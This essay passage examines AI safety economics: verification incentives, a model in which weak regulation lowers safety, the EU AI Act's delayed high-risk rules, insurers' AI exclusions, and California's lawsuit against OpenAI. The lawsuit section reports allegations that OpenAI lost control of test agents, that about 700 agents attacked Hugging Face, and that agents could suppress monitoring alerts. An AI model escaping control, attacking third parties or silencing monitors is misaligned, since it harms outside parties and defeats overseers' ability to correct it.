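The theory doesn't predict that all spending on verification will fall. Catalini and colleagues expect companies that can certify AI's work and take responsibility for it to earn a premium, and they advise investors to fund the tools this requires. Whether verification spending falls or these companies earn a premium depends mostly on who pays when unverified work fails. A company that has to compensate the victims would probably pay for certification.

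The argument assumes that human checking stays expensive and that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check. The company that doubled its code output saw no sudden drop in quality as human review declined, though slower damage is possible. If automated checks became cheap and reliably independent, the gap between doing work and checking it would close.

### How a weak rule can backfire

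If customers stop insisting on safety, the law could require it instead. But even a strictly enforced rule may not increase safety, as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows with two hypothetical companies. A general-purpose developer first brings a model to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

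In one example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the companies were already reaching. The developer adds nothing to the product's safety, because it knows the specialist must meet the requirement anyway. The specialist does all the safety work and barely breaks even, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245. The product's safety falls to 0.49. By the same arithmetic, a requirement of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38, almost a quarter less than with no rule.

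The result changes if the regulator covers both companies. Suppose the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1. The final product is then twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome even without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its part. The rule commits them both, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

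Whether a weak rule on specialists backfires depends on the developer moving first and on the two companies sharing revenue that grows with safety. In Tsoy's model, which has competing clients and a different cost formula, a weak rule changes nothing. A government that repealed such a rule might therefore do no harm, or even improve safety. Repealing a rule that had made companies do more is much riskier in both models.

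### Europe's postponed high-risk rules

The European Union has recently tried a milder version of repeal by delaying part of its AI Act. The Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, including ones that screen job applicants, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is now law and postpones those duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, dates the regulation's adoption by the Council and Parliament to May 29, 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) puts the Parliament's adoption in June.

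The duties for a list of sensitive uses will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months after the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028.

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards weren't ready, not because the AI had become safer. The standards tell companies what to test and document, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding duties. The European Commission had requested the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both deadlines. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

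Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU only bought time. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy professor Philip Haynes notes that the new law also expands restrictions on harmful uses such as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

Nobody seems to have measured how the delay affected spending on compliance. Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate that certain high-risk systems will each cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400. A company that can earn 5 percent a year on its money would save only about €2,500 by paying €40,400 sixteen months later. A company that expects the new deadline to hold has little financial reason to stop preparing, though much of the work may be easier once the standards exist.

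A company might reasonably wait if it expects another delay, since the standards have missed two deadlines and the rules have already been postponed once. Companies may also have paused the work because they had more urgent things to do. Surveying the same companies about their compliance budgets before and after May 2026 could distinguish these possibilities.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply, so during the delay Europe regulates the developers of these models more fully than the companies that adapt them for high-risk uses. The opposite arrangement backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model. In one of their numerical examples, regulating only the developer made products slightly safer, but regulating both companies worked better.

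When the high-risk rules do apply, they will address some harms to third parties. A job applicant rejected by software isn't the supplier's customer, so the applicant can't punish carelessness by taking business elsewhere. The law can require tests on the applicant's behalf before any harm occurs. But it requires them only for listed uses and products, so it gives developers little reason to worry about unlisted dangers or unreleased models.

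### California's case against OpenAI

Lawsuits can address dangers that no regulator has listed. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

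The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during experiments, tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed, and learned only days later, from Hugging Face, that it had lost control. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

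OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed reports, and has strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

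In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office makes an explicit argument about external costs, saying the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hugging Face wasn't buying the models that attacked it, and OpenAI was still testing them, so the case extends to the internal use of unreleased models, where customers' caution has almost no effect.

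The cost to OpenAI is very uncertain. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents, the penalty would be $3.5 million, less than OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to Britain's Alignment Project. But if it counted a million users misled by OpenAI, the penalty would be $5 billion.

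The state also wants OpenAI to repay any money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits may be hard to calculate for a model that OpenAI never sold. A court order to change how the company tests models could matter more than the money, since it could require isolation or monitoring even if those measures don't pay for themselves.

Tsoy's model helps predict when liability would increase spending on safety. If the law only moves an existing cost from clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount, and neither side changes its investment. If the law makes companies pay for harm they had ignored, b and safety effort both rise, provided that effort can prevent the harm. If it can't, liability mainly makes AI less profitable, and companies may even invest less. Better isolation can prevent some escapes, so California's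 claim should raise safety spending if it succeeds.

The suit can't have prompted most of the safeguards OpenAI has already added, because OpenAI announced a pause and new monitoring in August, before Bonta's office announced its investigation in September. The investigation may have influenced the changes OpenAI made afterward, but so may the September incident.

Florida's earlier case is about OpenAI's product, ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June 1 complaint that seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. Besides negligence and public nuisance, Florida claims strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was careful. Strict liability could give a developer a reason to prevent harm that ordinary precautions miss, although Florida would have to show that the doctrine applies to ChatGPT.

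Lawsuits can also affect how much developers publish. Boone describes how Bonta supports some of his accusations with OpenAI's own reports, including one about agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, but California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so silence could be risky too.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurance could turn the threat of a lawsuit into a regular bill. Suppose an insurer charges a firm $50,000 a year to cover accidents caused by its AI agents, but only $30,000 if the firm monitors them. Monitoring is then worth up to $20,000 a year to the firm, even if no customer asks for it. Because the insurer sees claims from many companies, it can also learn which precautions work.

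So far, however, insurers have been more willing to exclude AI risk than to price it. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She also says that most companies haven't bought a policy written specifically for AI. Her company would benefit from more demand for such policies, but other reports also describe a confused market.

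Many insurance policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report that found no clear standard and warned that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, thinks a broad exclusion could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Companies now use AI for everything from marketing to hiring (Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*), so an insurer could argue that many ordinary losses were related to AI.

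Exclusions might increase safety spending. In the simplified example, suppose insurance pays three-quarters of each loss and the premium doesn't depend on how careful the firm is. The firm then spends $10,000 on safety and has 40 accidents, as in the row where it pays a quarter of each loss. If the insurer excludes AI, the firm bears the whole loss again, spends $20,000 and has 20 accidents. But a firm can respond only if it knows about the exclusion, and according to Hinton's headline, most companies don't know they have lost their cover.

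A premium that rewards good precautions would be better than either, but insurers need to know which precautions to reward. According to Kenneally, standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If that is roughly right, insurers can't simply reuse their cybersecurity questionnaires.

Liability insurance also covers only what a company owes to other people. If the law doesn't make a developer pay for some harm, its insurer has no reason to care about that harm. Insurance can add external costs to a company's budget only after legislators or courts make the company liable for them.

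Catastrophes remain a problem even then, because every policy has a limit. An insurer with a $10 million limit pays the same $10 million whether an accident does $10 million or $10 billion of damage. It would give a discount for precautions that make such accidents rarer, but it gains nothing from precautions that only make them smaller.
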